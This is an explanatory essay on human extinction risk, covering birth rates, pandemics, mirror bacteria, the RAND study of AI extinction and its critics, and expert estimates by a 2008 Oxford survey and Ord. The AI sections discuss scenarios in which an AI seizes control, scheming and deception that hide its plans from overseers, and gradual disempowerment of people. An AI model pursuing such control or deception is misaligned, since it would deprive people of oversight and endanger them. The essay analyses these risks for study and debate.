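The formula ignores the population's age structure. This matters little over centuries, but over a few decades it makes the decline look too fast, because many people from earlier, larger generations are still alive. If the world average fell to one child per woman today, the formula would still give about 1.3 billion people in 2100, and the true number would be higher. Below-replacement fertility therefore adds practically nothing to the risk of extinction by 2100, though an older and smaller population might cope less well with some other disaster.

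On the same formula, an average of 2.0 children per woman would reduce the population to 5,000 in about 9,000 years, within Gee's 10,000, if fertility stayed that slightly too low for 300 generations. But birth rates differ between groups. Suppose a community of one million people kept having 2.5 children per woman while the rest of the world had 1.5. In the 1,300 years that everyone else would take to fall to 5,000, the community would grow to nearly two billion. In practice, many of its children would adopt their neighbours' habits, and its birth rate might fall too. But low birth rates would cause extinction only if every such group kept shrinking for centuries, even as land and housing became more plentiful.

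## Pandemics, natural and engineered

Disease outbreaks have been the deadliest events in recorded history. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed more than 50 million people, and smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many over the twentieth century. A pandemic could cut the population far faster than falling birth rates, though it would leave farms and power stations intact. Researchers who have reviewed the evidence think a natural disease is very unlikely to cause human extinction. The risk from engineered diseases is harder to estimate because there are no past cases to count, and published estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

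### What past epidemics show

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists some of the worst losses on record. The table adds two widely cited estimates, for the 1918 pandemic and for the Americas as a whole. The last column applies each death rate to today's 8.2 billion people, only to show scale.

| Epidemic | Population affected | Share who died | Survivors if the same share died worldwide today |
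|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | World | 1 to 5% | 7.8 to 8.1 billion |
| Plague of Justinian, 6th century | World | Over 10% | Under 7.4 billion |
| Black Death, 14th century | Europe | Over 25% | Under 6.2 billion |
| Epidemics after European contact | Indigenous peoples of the Americas | About 90% | 820 million |
| Epidemics after European contact | Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America | 98% | 160 million |

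The 1918 influenza reached almost every human community, decades before mass air travel, so living somewhere remote does not guarantee safety from a pandemic. But at least 95% of people survived it, which makes it a poor guide to a disease with a much higher death rate. The course of the same outbreak today is also hard to predict, because people travel faster but have far better medicine.

The losses in the Americas are more alarming. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that diseases from Europe killed about 90% of the indigenous population in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. Indigenous people had no immunity to any of these diseases, and nearly everyone today would likewise lack immunity to a new one. However, the deaths were spread over several generations, and colonists also killed, enslaved and displaced people, so disease alone would probably have killed less than 90%. Most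 colonists survived the same diseases, so the species as a whole was never in danger. Even the Western Abenaki, who lost 98% of their people, still have communities in Quebec and New England.

Smith and colleagues reported in 2009 that infectious disease had contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500. This is a share of extinctions, not the chance that a given species will die out from disease. Most of the recorded cases are amphibians. The one mammal that Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention is a rat from Christmas Island, where a single outbreak could reach the whole population. The true share may be higher, since most of these species disappeared unobserved. Even so, the record mainly shows that disease can finish off a species with a small range, and humans have one of the widest ranges of any mammal.

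### Why a natural disease is unlikely to kill everyone

To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach the most remote communities, kill even the few people with genetic resistance, and spread despite every attempt to detect, treat or contain it. If a disease infected 99.9% of humanity and killed 99% of those infected, about 8 million people would escape infection and another 82 million would recover. Those 90 million survivors would be 18,000 times the 2022 tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 people.

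Evolution may also limit how lethal a pandemic becomes. A strain that kills quickly often has less time to spread, so the strains that spread most widely tend not to be the most lethal. Biologists know of exceptions, so this tendency makes a maximally lethal pandemic less likely but does not rule it out.

Humanity's long survival is further evidence that a natural pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction, because the limits Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated cover all natural hazards, including disease. Baum's objection is stronger for disease than for asteroids, because modern travel spreads infections quickly. But there are also far more people now, and they have vaccines and hospitals.

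A natural pandemic is more plausible as one of several causes of extinction than as the only one. It could strike the hungry survivors of a nuclear war, for example, or start a collapse that left people exposed to other threats. Rodriguez's analysis suggests that the other causes would still have to contribute a great deal.

### How Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the engineered risk

Evolution's tendency to restrain lethal strains applies only to diseases that arise in nature. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that biotechnology could produce diseases that nature would not. They think extinction this way may be extremely unlikely, but they do not rule it out. They note that no existing disease has all the features that extinction would require. They found no evidence that any state had tried to build a biological weapon that could cause human extinction, and the few groups that wanted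 to kill most or all of humanity have lacked the means. They think this could change if international agreements broke down or the technology became much easier to use.

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity," a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, estimates the probability of human extinction from a pandemic in several ways, because there are no past cases to count. The first is an informal survey of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, whose median answers for extinction by 2100 were 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one. The survey asked about extinction directly, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered the answers highly subjective and probably unreliable.

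They also used an earlier assessment of accidents in US research on dangerous pathogens, which put the chance of a resulting global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four on the assumption that the US does a quarter of such research. This gave 0.016 to 0.8% a year, or a 2 to 55% chance of at least one such pandemic over a century. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary" and intended to be very conservative. Because the final estimate includes collapse, it measures the risk of existential catastrophe, not of extinction alone.

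Their remaining estimates extend the pattern of past violence to events far larger than any on record. Small attacks are much more common than large ones, and studies of chemical and biological terrorism suggest that

P(an attack kills more than x people) = x^(−0.5)

so each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an attack about three times rarer. For 5 billion deaths the formula gives about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance of extinction after an attack on that scale, which gives a risk of 1.4 in a million each year. They did the same for war, using an exponent of 0.41 and one new war every two years, and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible in a tenth of the worst cases.

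| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction over a century | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic (to 2100) | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Survey, natural pandemic (to 2100) | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Research accidents and misuse | 0.00016 to 0.008% | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Pattern of past terrorism | 0.014% | 1 in 7,000 |
| Pattern of past wars | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |

### How far to trust the figures

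The extrapolation from terrorism is the easiest to check, and it has several problems. The formula counts at least one death for every attack, but only one of the 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite killed anybody. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold, to roughly 1 in 300,000. The estimate is also very sensitive to the exponent, since raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 would make the risk nine times lower and reducing it to 0.4 would make the risk nine times higher. The formula also has no upper limit on deaths. Among the attacks it predicts with over 5 billion deaths, more than three-quarters would kill more people than are now alive, so the pattern must break down before that point.

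The 10% chance of extinction after such an attack is another guess, and it looks high. Five billion deaths would leave more than three billion people alive, and Rodriguez thought extinction unlikely even with far fewer survivors.

These corrections all lower the estimate, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie left out what they regard as the main source of future danger. Their models use historical data, so they cannot account for a technology that gives many more people much greater power. They also do not account for better vaccines and surveillance, which could reduce the risk by many orders of magnitude. The researchers say that even their wide range of estimates could be far from the truth.

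They argue that this uncertainty should not reassure anyone. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly wrong and that the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the original figure. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of error. The reasoning is sound, and it is a good reason to distrust any very small number. But the answer now depends on the 1% and the 1 in 1,000, which are themselves guesses, so the argument cannot show how large the risk is.

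Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the next century is higher than any of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's, and the philosopher David Thorstad considers it too high. It is a personal judgement that is not based on past cases. An engineered pandemic seems unlikely to cause extinction this century, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compared the cost of reducing extinction risk with other health spending. If people in the distant future count as much as people now, the cost is at most about $1,600 per year of life saved on any of their risk estimates, and usually far less. If a government discounts future benefits by 5% a year, the choice of estimate matters. The survey answers then give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000, which a rich country would often accept in its health service, while the figures for research accidents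 give $330,000 to $16 million, more than it would accept.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where nobody can specify the probabilities. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, the speaker puts catastrophic risk in this category but argues for keeping cost–benefit analysis, because it is a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

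### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, because such bacteria could cause harm on an unprecedented scale. No such organism exists, and the ability to make one is at least a decade away, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, knew of no research group trying to make one.

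Scientists and funders have since made only voluntary commitments. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported in February that several US funders had refused to pay for such work, but that the major scientific bodies had not adopted a moratorium.

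The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as a step towards government action. It has also convened an international panel that is drafting recommendations (Carnegie Endowment, *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*). In October 2026 the European Commission's ethics advisers urged policymakers to discuss now where research should stop (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *Advances and risks in mirror life research*). Most of the remaining disagreement is about that boundary, because some related work on individual molecules could lead to useful medicines.

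There is no better basis for assigning a probability to mirror life than to other engineered organisms. WHO says the group behind the 2024 warning was the first to assess the risks thoroughly, and WHO gives no figure for extinction. A brief by a UN scientific advisory board, published by the United Nations University, calls mirror life a possible catastrophic threat to humanity "in some scenarios".

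Parts of the case still depend on theory and computer simulation. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that laboratory tests could establish whether the risk is as high as scientists thought. His centre has listed questions for such tests, which would not themselves bring anyone closer to creating mirror life.

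## Artificial intelligence: RAND's 2025 scenario study and the replies

Artificial intelligence could make several of the dangers already described more likely, for instance by helping someone start an epidemic. Some researchers also fear that AI systems could themselves become a danger if they pursued aims that conflict with human ones and people could no longer stop them. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*

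Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. He found pandemics and nuclear war much more tangible than "AI doom", and proposed a project to find out whether AI could really cause human extinction. In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published the results as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The study dealt only with extinction from AI, whereas RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government had covered six hazards and catastrophes of many sizes.

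### A hypothesis to disprove

Vermeer explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this for nuclear war, disease and deliberate alteration of the climate. They did not count a global catastrophe or a collapse as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

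The study therefore assesses only whether the chance of human extinction could be more than negligible, without estimating a probability. Vermeer doubted that forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which he said often fall between 0 and 10%, were much use to policymakers.

The team judged that nuclear war would most likely not cause extinction, even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Famine research also projects many survivors. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, even if an AI made it worse, because people would move to wherever they could still live. The team could not rule out extinction through disease, or through a deliberate change to the climate far more extreme than ordinary warming. The main obstacle to extinction through disease would be that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger.

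Vermeer stresses that none of these outcomes could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult to achieve. The team also expected that people would probably have time to notice such an attempt and respond. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with the necessary abilities, perhaps without meaning to, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

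The starting hypothesis survived largely because it included the word "conclusively". One good counterexample would refute a flat claim that no such scenario exists, and the team found two areas where it could not rule one out. The same findings would also not have refuted the opposite hypothesis, that AI could end the species. The researchers' choice put the burden of proof on people who expect extinction. That is normal practice in science, but a safety engineer would usually treat a new machine as dangerous until someone had shown otherwise.

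Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, because people care a lot about its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers measures that would help in any case, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, monitoring more closely for new epidemics and funding AI safety research. These are sensible suggestions, but the scenario work does not establish that a halt would be a mistake, because the team did not estimate how large the benefits are or how likely the catastrophe is.

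### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about such dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI would not have to kill everyone to defeat humanity. People who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI might not need force if it could persuade or pay people to cooperate. Once it had control, the Observatory argues, it could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time.

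The Dutch example is weaker than it looks. The German army had already overrun much of the country, so the bombing alone did not cause the surrender, and outside armies ended the occupation after five years by defeating Germany. But during those years the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which strongly supports the Observatory's claim that control makes killing far easier. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to defeat it.

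The objection changes the calculation. An estimate of extinction from AI needs to include a route that the RAND team did not examine:

P(extinction) ≈ P(direct attack succeeds) + P(loss of control) × P(extinction given loss of control)

A reader can accept all of the RAND study's conclusions and still be very worried about extinction from AI. As an invented example, suppose a reader concludes from the study that a direct attack has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending the species by 2100. If the reader also thinks that people have a 5% chance of losing control to AI by then, and that extinction would follow before 2100 in a tenth of those cases, loss of control adds a 0.5% risk of extinction, which is 500 times the risk from a direct attack.

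The objection is weaker for the period up to 2100. In a reply to a sceptical reader, the Observatory says an AI in control would have no need to hurry, since it could have billions of years. But such an AI might not cause extinction this century, or ever. Permanent loss of control would still count as an existential catastrophe from the day it began. So even if RAND is right that killing everyone is very hard, that narrower conclusion offers little reassurance about AI in general.

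Other RAND researchers take that danger seriously enough to plan for it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) advises governments and developers to foster strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start.

### Why AI might not behave like other hazards

Unlike an asteroid, an intelligent adversary can respond to what its victims do. This undermines one of the best reasons to expect survivors, that many scattered groups would all have to die out. Rodriguez's estimate of a 1 in 5,000 chance that 80 groups would all die out, if each had a 90% chance of doing so, assumes that their fates are independent. If a single adversary determined whether they all survived or all died out, the chance would be 90%. For a hostile AI, the chance would be at an unknown point between these two figures.

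Humanity's long survival is not evidence that it would survive an AI attack either, because no human ancestor faced a more intelligent opponent. But people can also adapt, and they would be trying to stop the AI. The RAND team assumed a deliberate attacker and still thought people would probably have time to respond.

The Observatory also complains that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate. It calls predicting the choices of something much cleverer than oneself "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology". The history of weapons supports this point, since an analyst in 1900 listing the ways a war could threaten humanity would have missed nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons turned out to be unlikely to kill everyone, so an unforeseen method of attack would not necessarily cause extinction.

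One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools, and said the study's critics should name a strategy that would work. The Observatory responded with its argument about control and did not name one. The request is reasonable, but anyone who thought they knew such a strategy would have good reason not to publish it, so the lack of a published example is weak evidence that none exists.

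Humans could also die out as a side effect of an AI pursuing its own purposes. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, mostly by taking over their habitat. An AI that controlled the world's land and energy might similarly leave too little for people to live on. Vermeer's point that extinction could not happen by accident applies to the scenarios his team examined, not to an AI that is indifferent to people. But people would resist if they could, so this route also depends on their having already lost control.

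In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless people change course. He thinks it could be more likely than not that humanity would then be completely disempowered and go extinct, either quickly, through a rogue AI, or gradually. The gradual route is possible because governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems filled those roles more cheaply, ordinary people could slowly lose their influence until they could no longer secure what they need to live.

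### The warnings of September 2026

The argument about control reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned on X that AI developers sincerely fear their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

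Others who supported Coxon were less specific about the outcome. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected fairly gradual progress, now sees a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as saying "Most people could die", which would be a global catastrophe but not extinction.

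Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that would protect them from competitors. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Coxon's case, since he left two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He and his colleagues are probably sincere, and they have seen models that the public has not, so their alarm deserves some weight. But they gave few details that an outsider could check, and the Axios journalists called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

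### The sceptics' answer

Sceptics have long argued that people would turn a dangerous machine off. In an older Scientific American article, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, doubted that humans would fail to notice what was happening. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in the same article that people who imagine AI seizing power are projecting a domineering human personality onto it. The RAND team partly relies on Schmidt's assumption when it expects people to have time to respond. Vermeer notes that developers have since observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception. This weakens both arguments, because an AI that hides what it is doing would be harder to notice in time.

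Current systems cannot yet cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at long-term planning and evading oversight, among other things. Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, most of the argument about control fails. But his claim is a forecast about a rapidly improving technology, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that models are already becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities.

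Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes an objection that does not depend on how capable AI becomes. He treats risk as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is what could be lost, here all human lives, and vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm them. In the usual scenarios, he says, the hazard is a disease or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. It is for other sciences to determine whether such a hazard could kill everyone. If people could eventually create the same danger without AI, the remedy is stronger public health institutions and laws that apply to everybody.

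He is right that AI researchers have no special knowledge of epidemics, and Vermeer's team did the kind of analysis he wants. But AI could still greatly increase the risk. If it made a weapon available ten years sooner, defences would have ten years less to improve, and if it made the weapon easier to obtain, more people might use it.

Benthall accepts that an AI dominating humanity would be a different problem. He discusses a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the apex intelligence should "go ask a chicken". Benthall doubts that domination would be easy, because humanity is diverse and resilient, and he wants researchers to study how past attempts to dominate it fared. An AI would also need energy and components that people could sabotage, and somebody would have to pay its running costs. Taken literally,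 Hinton's comparison suggests subjugation more than extinction, though an AI might have no use for humans. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today because humans find them useful.

### Facts and ways of reasoning

Vermeer's team and its critics hardly dispute what a given disaster would do to the human population. Their factual disagreements are mostly about AI: whether anyone can build a system capable of taking control, how long it would depend on people for power and repairs, and whether people would detect its plans in time. Experiments and experience can gradually settle these questions, but perhaps too late for the answers to be useful.

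More evidence would do less to settle how to treat dangers that nobody has thought of. Suppose someone starts with probability p that a workable route to extinction exists, and that researchers would find it with probability d if it did. If they search and find nothing, the probability falls to

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

An unsuccessful search lowers a starting figure of 50% to 9% if d is 90%, but only to 47% if d is 10%. Sceptics implicitly assume d is high, because the laws of physics and biology limit an AI as much as anyone else. The Observatory assumes it is low, because the searchers are less intelligent than the AI they are trying to anticipate. The RAND team did not search outside its three areas, so d is zero for any other route and the starting figure does not change.

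They also disagree about whether a probability is worth giving when the evidence is so thin. Vermeer's team gave none. Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10 to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

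## The first expert estimates: the 2008 Oxford survey and The Precipice

Hinton's description also fits most early estimates of the total risk, in which individual writers weighed all the hazards together. In 1996 Leslie, the philosopher who defends the doomsday argument, thought humanity might have as much as a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries. At a steady rate, a 30% risk over five centuries is about 7% a century. The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) used a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% a century, to decide how much weight to give to benefits in the distant future. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of risk estimates, left this figure out because it was not meant as an estimate.

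In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave our present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of lasting until 2100. Writers often misreport this as a chance of extinction, and the book's title probably encouraged the misreading. Aird listed Rees's odds under total risk, alongside estimates of extinction, but warned that the figures in each category seldom measure exactly the same thing. He converted eight of the total-risk estimates to a risk per century, and they average 18.2%, or 13.5% without Rees's.

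### The Oxford survey

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, held a conference on global catastrophic risks in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire on which participants, most of them academics, gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. It does not state what the respondents specialised in or how many there were, though readers can estimate the number from plots that show each answer as a grey dot.

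For each hazard, respondents estimated the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. The first three columns of figures below show the median estimates. The last column divides the median for extinction by the median for at least a billion deaths. This is only a rough guide to how likely respondents thought extinction would be after a disaster that killed at least a billion people, because the two medians may come from different respondents.

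| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
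| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% | – |

Respondents feared weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of building things atom by atom, as much as they feared AI. They seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The 10% for nuclear war is hard to reconcile with the famine research, since about a billion people still have food even in its worst case.

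If the hazards were independent, their separate extinction medians would combine to about 16%, excluding nuclear wars, which the row for all wars already includes. The 19% for any cause is a little higher, which makes sense because the list was incomplete. It omitted climate change and asteroids, which some respondents added, along with totalitarian world government and physics experiments. But medians do not add up reliably, so the three-point gap is not an estimate of the risk from unlisted hazards.

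Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had dropped blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero, so the reported medians could be much too high. If 12 people gave a figure and another 8 left a blank to mean zero, the median for all 20 would lie between the second- and third-lowest of the 12 figures.

They also expected several biases. People tend to give a higher total when someone has split an event into named parts, which is called unpacking bias. People also overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, and these respondents were at a conference about disasters. The attendees may already have been more worried than other experts.

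One of the survey's forecasts has already come true, since COVID-19 has killed many more than a million people, though whether it began naturally is still disputed. Correctly forecasting such a common kind of event does not test the survey's extinction estimates. Despite its weaknesses, the survey was for years the only source that covered so many hazards, and Aird gave it a quality weighting of 10, against 1 for Ord's book.

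### Ord's table

Ord, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. It contains the best-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from each hazard over the next hundred years, to about 2120.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
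| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other harm to the environment | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very large volcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

"Other human-made risks" include nanotechnology, a permanent dystopia and microbes brought back from other planets.

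These figures include unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, and Ord gave no separate figures for extinction. The difference can be large. He thought most of the remaining risk from natural pandemics came from a collapse that proved permanent, so his figure for extinction from natural pandemics must be below 1 in 20,000. For AI, the 1 in 10 would include a future in which people survived but never regained control.

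Ord reached these numbers by starting with an impression of each risk, adjusting it for the scientific evidence, and usually rounding to the nearest factor of ten, rather than by calculating them from a model. For natural hazards he could use the fossil record and the frequency of past events. For AI, he began with the expert view that there was about an even chance of someone building systems within a century that outperform humans at almost every task. He then argued that it would not be shocking if such systems took over humanity's future. His overall estimate of 1 in 10 for AI implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such systems are built.

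The 1 in 6 depends almost entirely on the top four rows. AI accounts for about half of the total, and a little over a quarter comes from the unforeseen and "other" human-made risks, for which there is hardly any evidence. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only 0.3 percentage points. Someone who accepted Ord's estimates for the familiar hazards but left out the top four would put the total at about 1 in 300.

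Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. A threefold margin looks too narrow for the newer hazards. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk from laboratory research on influenza that differ by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same simple model.

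Ord's total of 1 in 6 also assumes that humanity will come to take these dangers seriously and act on them. If people carried on as they were, he thought the risk would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3. Beard and colleagues generally assume that published estimates describe a world in which people keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. On that basis, 1 in 3 is the figure to compare with other people's estimates.

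Climate change may also add more risk than the estimate in its row, because it could make other disasters more likely. Aird quotes an interview in which Ord guessed that removing climate change from the next century would reduce the total risk by between 0.1% and 1%, which Aird takes to mean percentage points.

Ord and the Oxford respondents clearly disagreed about nuclear war. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of their median, even though it covers a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. They may have agreed about AI, because Ord's 10% covers more than extinction, which could explain why it is higher than the respondents' 5%.

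### What Ord has revised

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the hazards. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were heavily rounded and none of the risks had changed much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction in the risk.

Ord's case on climate rests on emissions and climate sensitivity. Emissions are well below the worst scenario scientists had considered. When he wrote the book, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity left about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from values that high. The IPCC has since judged it 95% likely that the value is below 5°C. Ord points out that lower emissions reduced the danger, while the sensitivity research showed that it had always been smaller than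 thought.

Ord had rated the extinction risk from nuclear war as low partly because no one knew of a way that a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction. By 2024 Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last major US–Russian arms treaty was due to expire in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had also withdrawn from the field. Ord thought arsenals would most likely grow, which would weaken his reason for the low rating, though he did not estimate by how much.

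COVID-19 gave him evidence in both directions. Health institutions performed worse than he had expected, and countries united against the disease for only a few months. But several vaccines were ready within a year, though experts had expected them to take at least two.

On AI, he was encouraged that governments had begun to act and alarmed that the largest technology companies were now racing each other. He was also somewhat reassured that the leading systems had become language models, which do not pursue goals by default. He thought their abilities might level off near the human range because they learn from human writing. Both points are less reassuring now, because developers routinely build agents from language models and some models have solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

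### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

Thorstad, who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has said that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening". But he objects that Ord and others publish high figures without strong enough arguments for them.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Exaggerating the risks* that the chapter on pandemics in *The Precipice* does not support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord lists accidents in which diseases escaped from laboratories, but Thorstad replies that these point to a pandemic on the scale of 1918, which would not be an existential catastrophe. A long study of risky research, done for the US government, modelled at most 80 million deaths. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed 9,000 scientists, but an expert Thorstad quotes judged that it never produced a weapon that would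 have changed the outcome of a battle.

Ord's remaining argument is that as biotechnology spreads, more people will be able to do great harm, including the rare few who want to. His main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out deadly chemical attacks in the 1990s. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that wanting to do so would not have given it the means. He also notes that the highest published estimate based on past violence, presumably Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 7,000, is far below Ord's 1 in 30.

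Thorstad also objects to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. He says Ord gave no reason to think a permanent collapse is that likely rather than far less likely. He doubts that even 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe.

One reader replied that the thought experiment should instead consider 10,000 different natural pandemics, some much deadlier than COVID-19. The same reader pointed out that evidence about biology in 2023, or about a Soviet programme that used 1980s science, is a poor guide to what people might be able to do in 2085. That is a good reply, because Ord's estimate mostly concerns technology that does not exist yet. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and still found Ord's figure "ad hoc and opaque".

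Another critic questioned Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's figure. Thorstad's evidence came from a few groups of researchers, including a panel that one of them had convened, which is too little to establish what most experts think. Thorstad makes a good case that the book does not justify 1 in 30, but he cannot show that the true figure is tiny because of the same gaps in the evidence.

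On climate change, Thorstad relied mainly on Halstead's report. Ord's 1 in 1,000 is about a hundred times Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk. Some readers objected that this compared only two authors from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, and ignored most climate research. Others noted that Ord had adjusted a rough starting figure, while Halstead had worked through scenarios in detail. Halstead accepted that his section on one extreme form of warming needed revision, but he still thought Ord's estimate was too high. The criticism looks stronger on climate change than on pandemics, because researchers can study warming directly. Ord also revised his own view of the risk downward.

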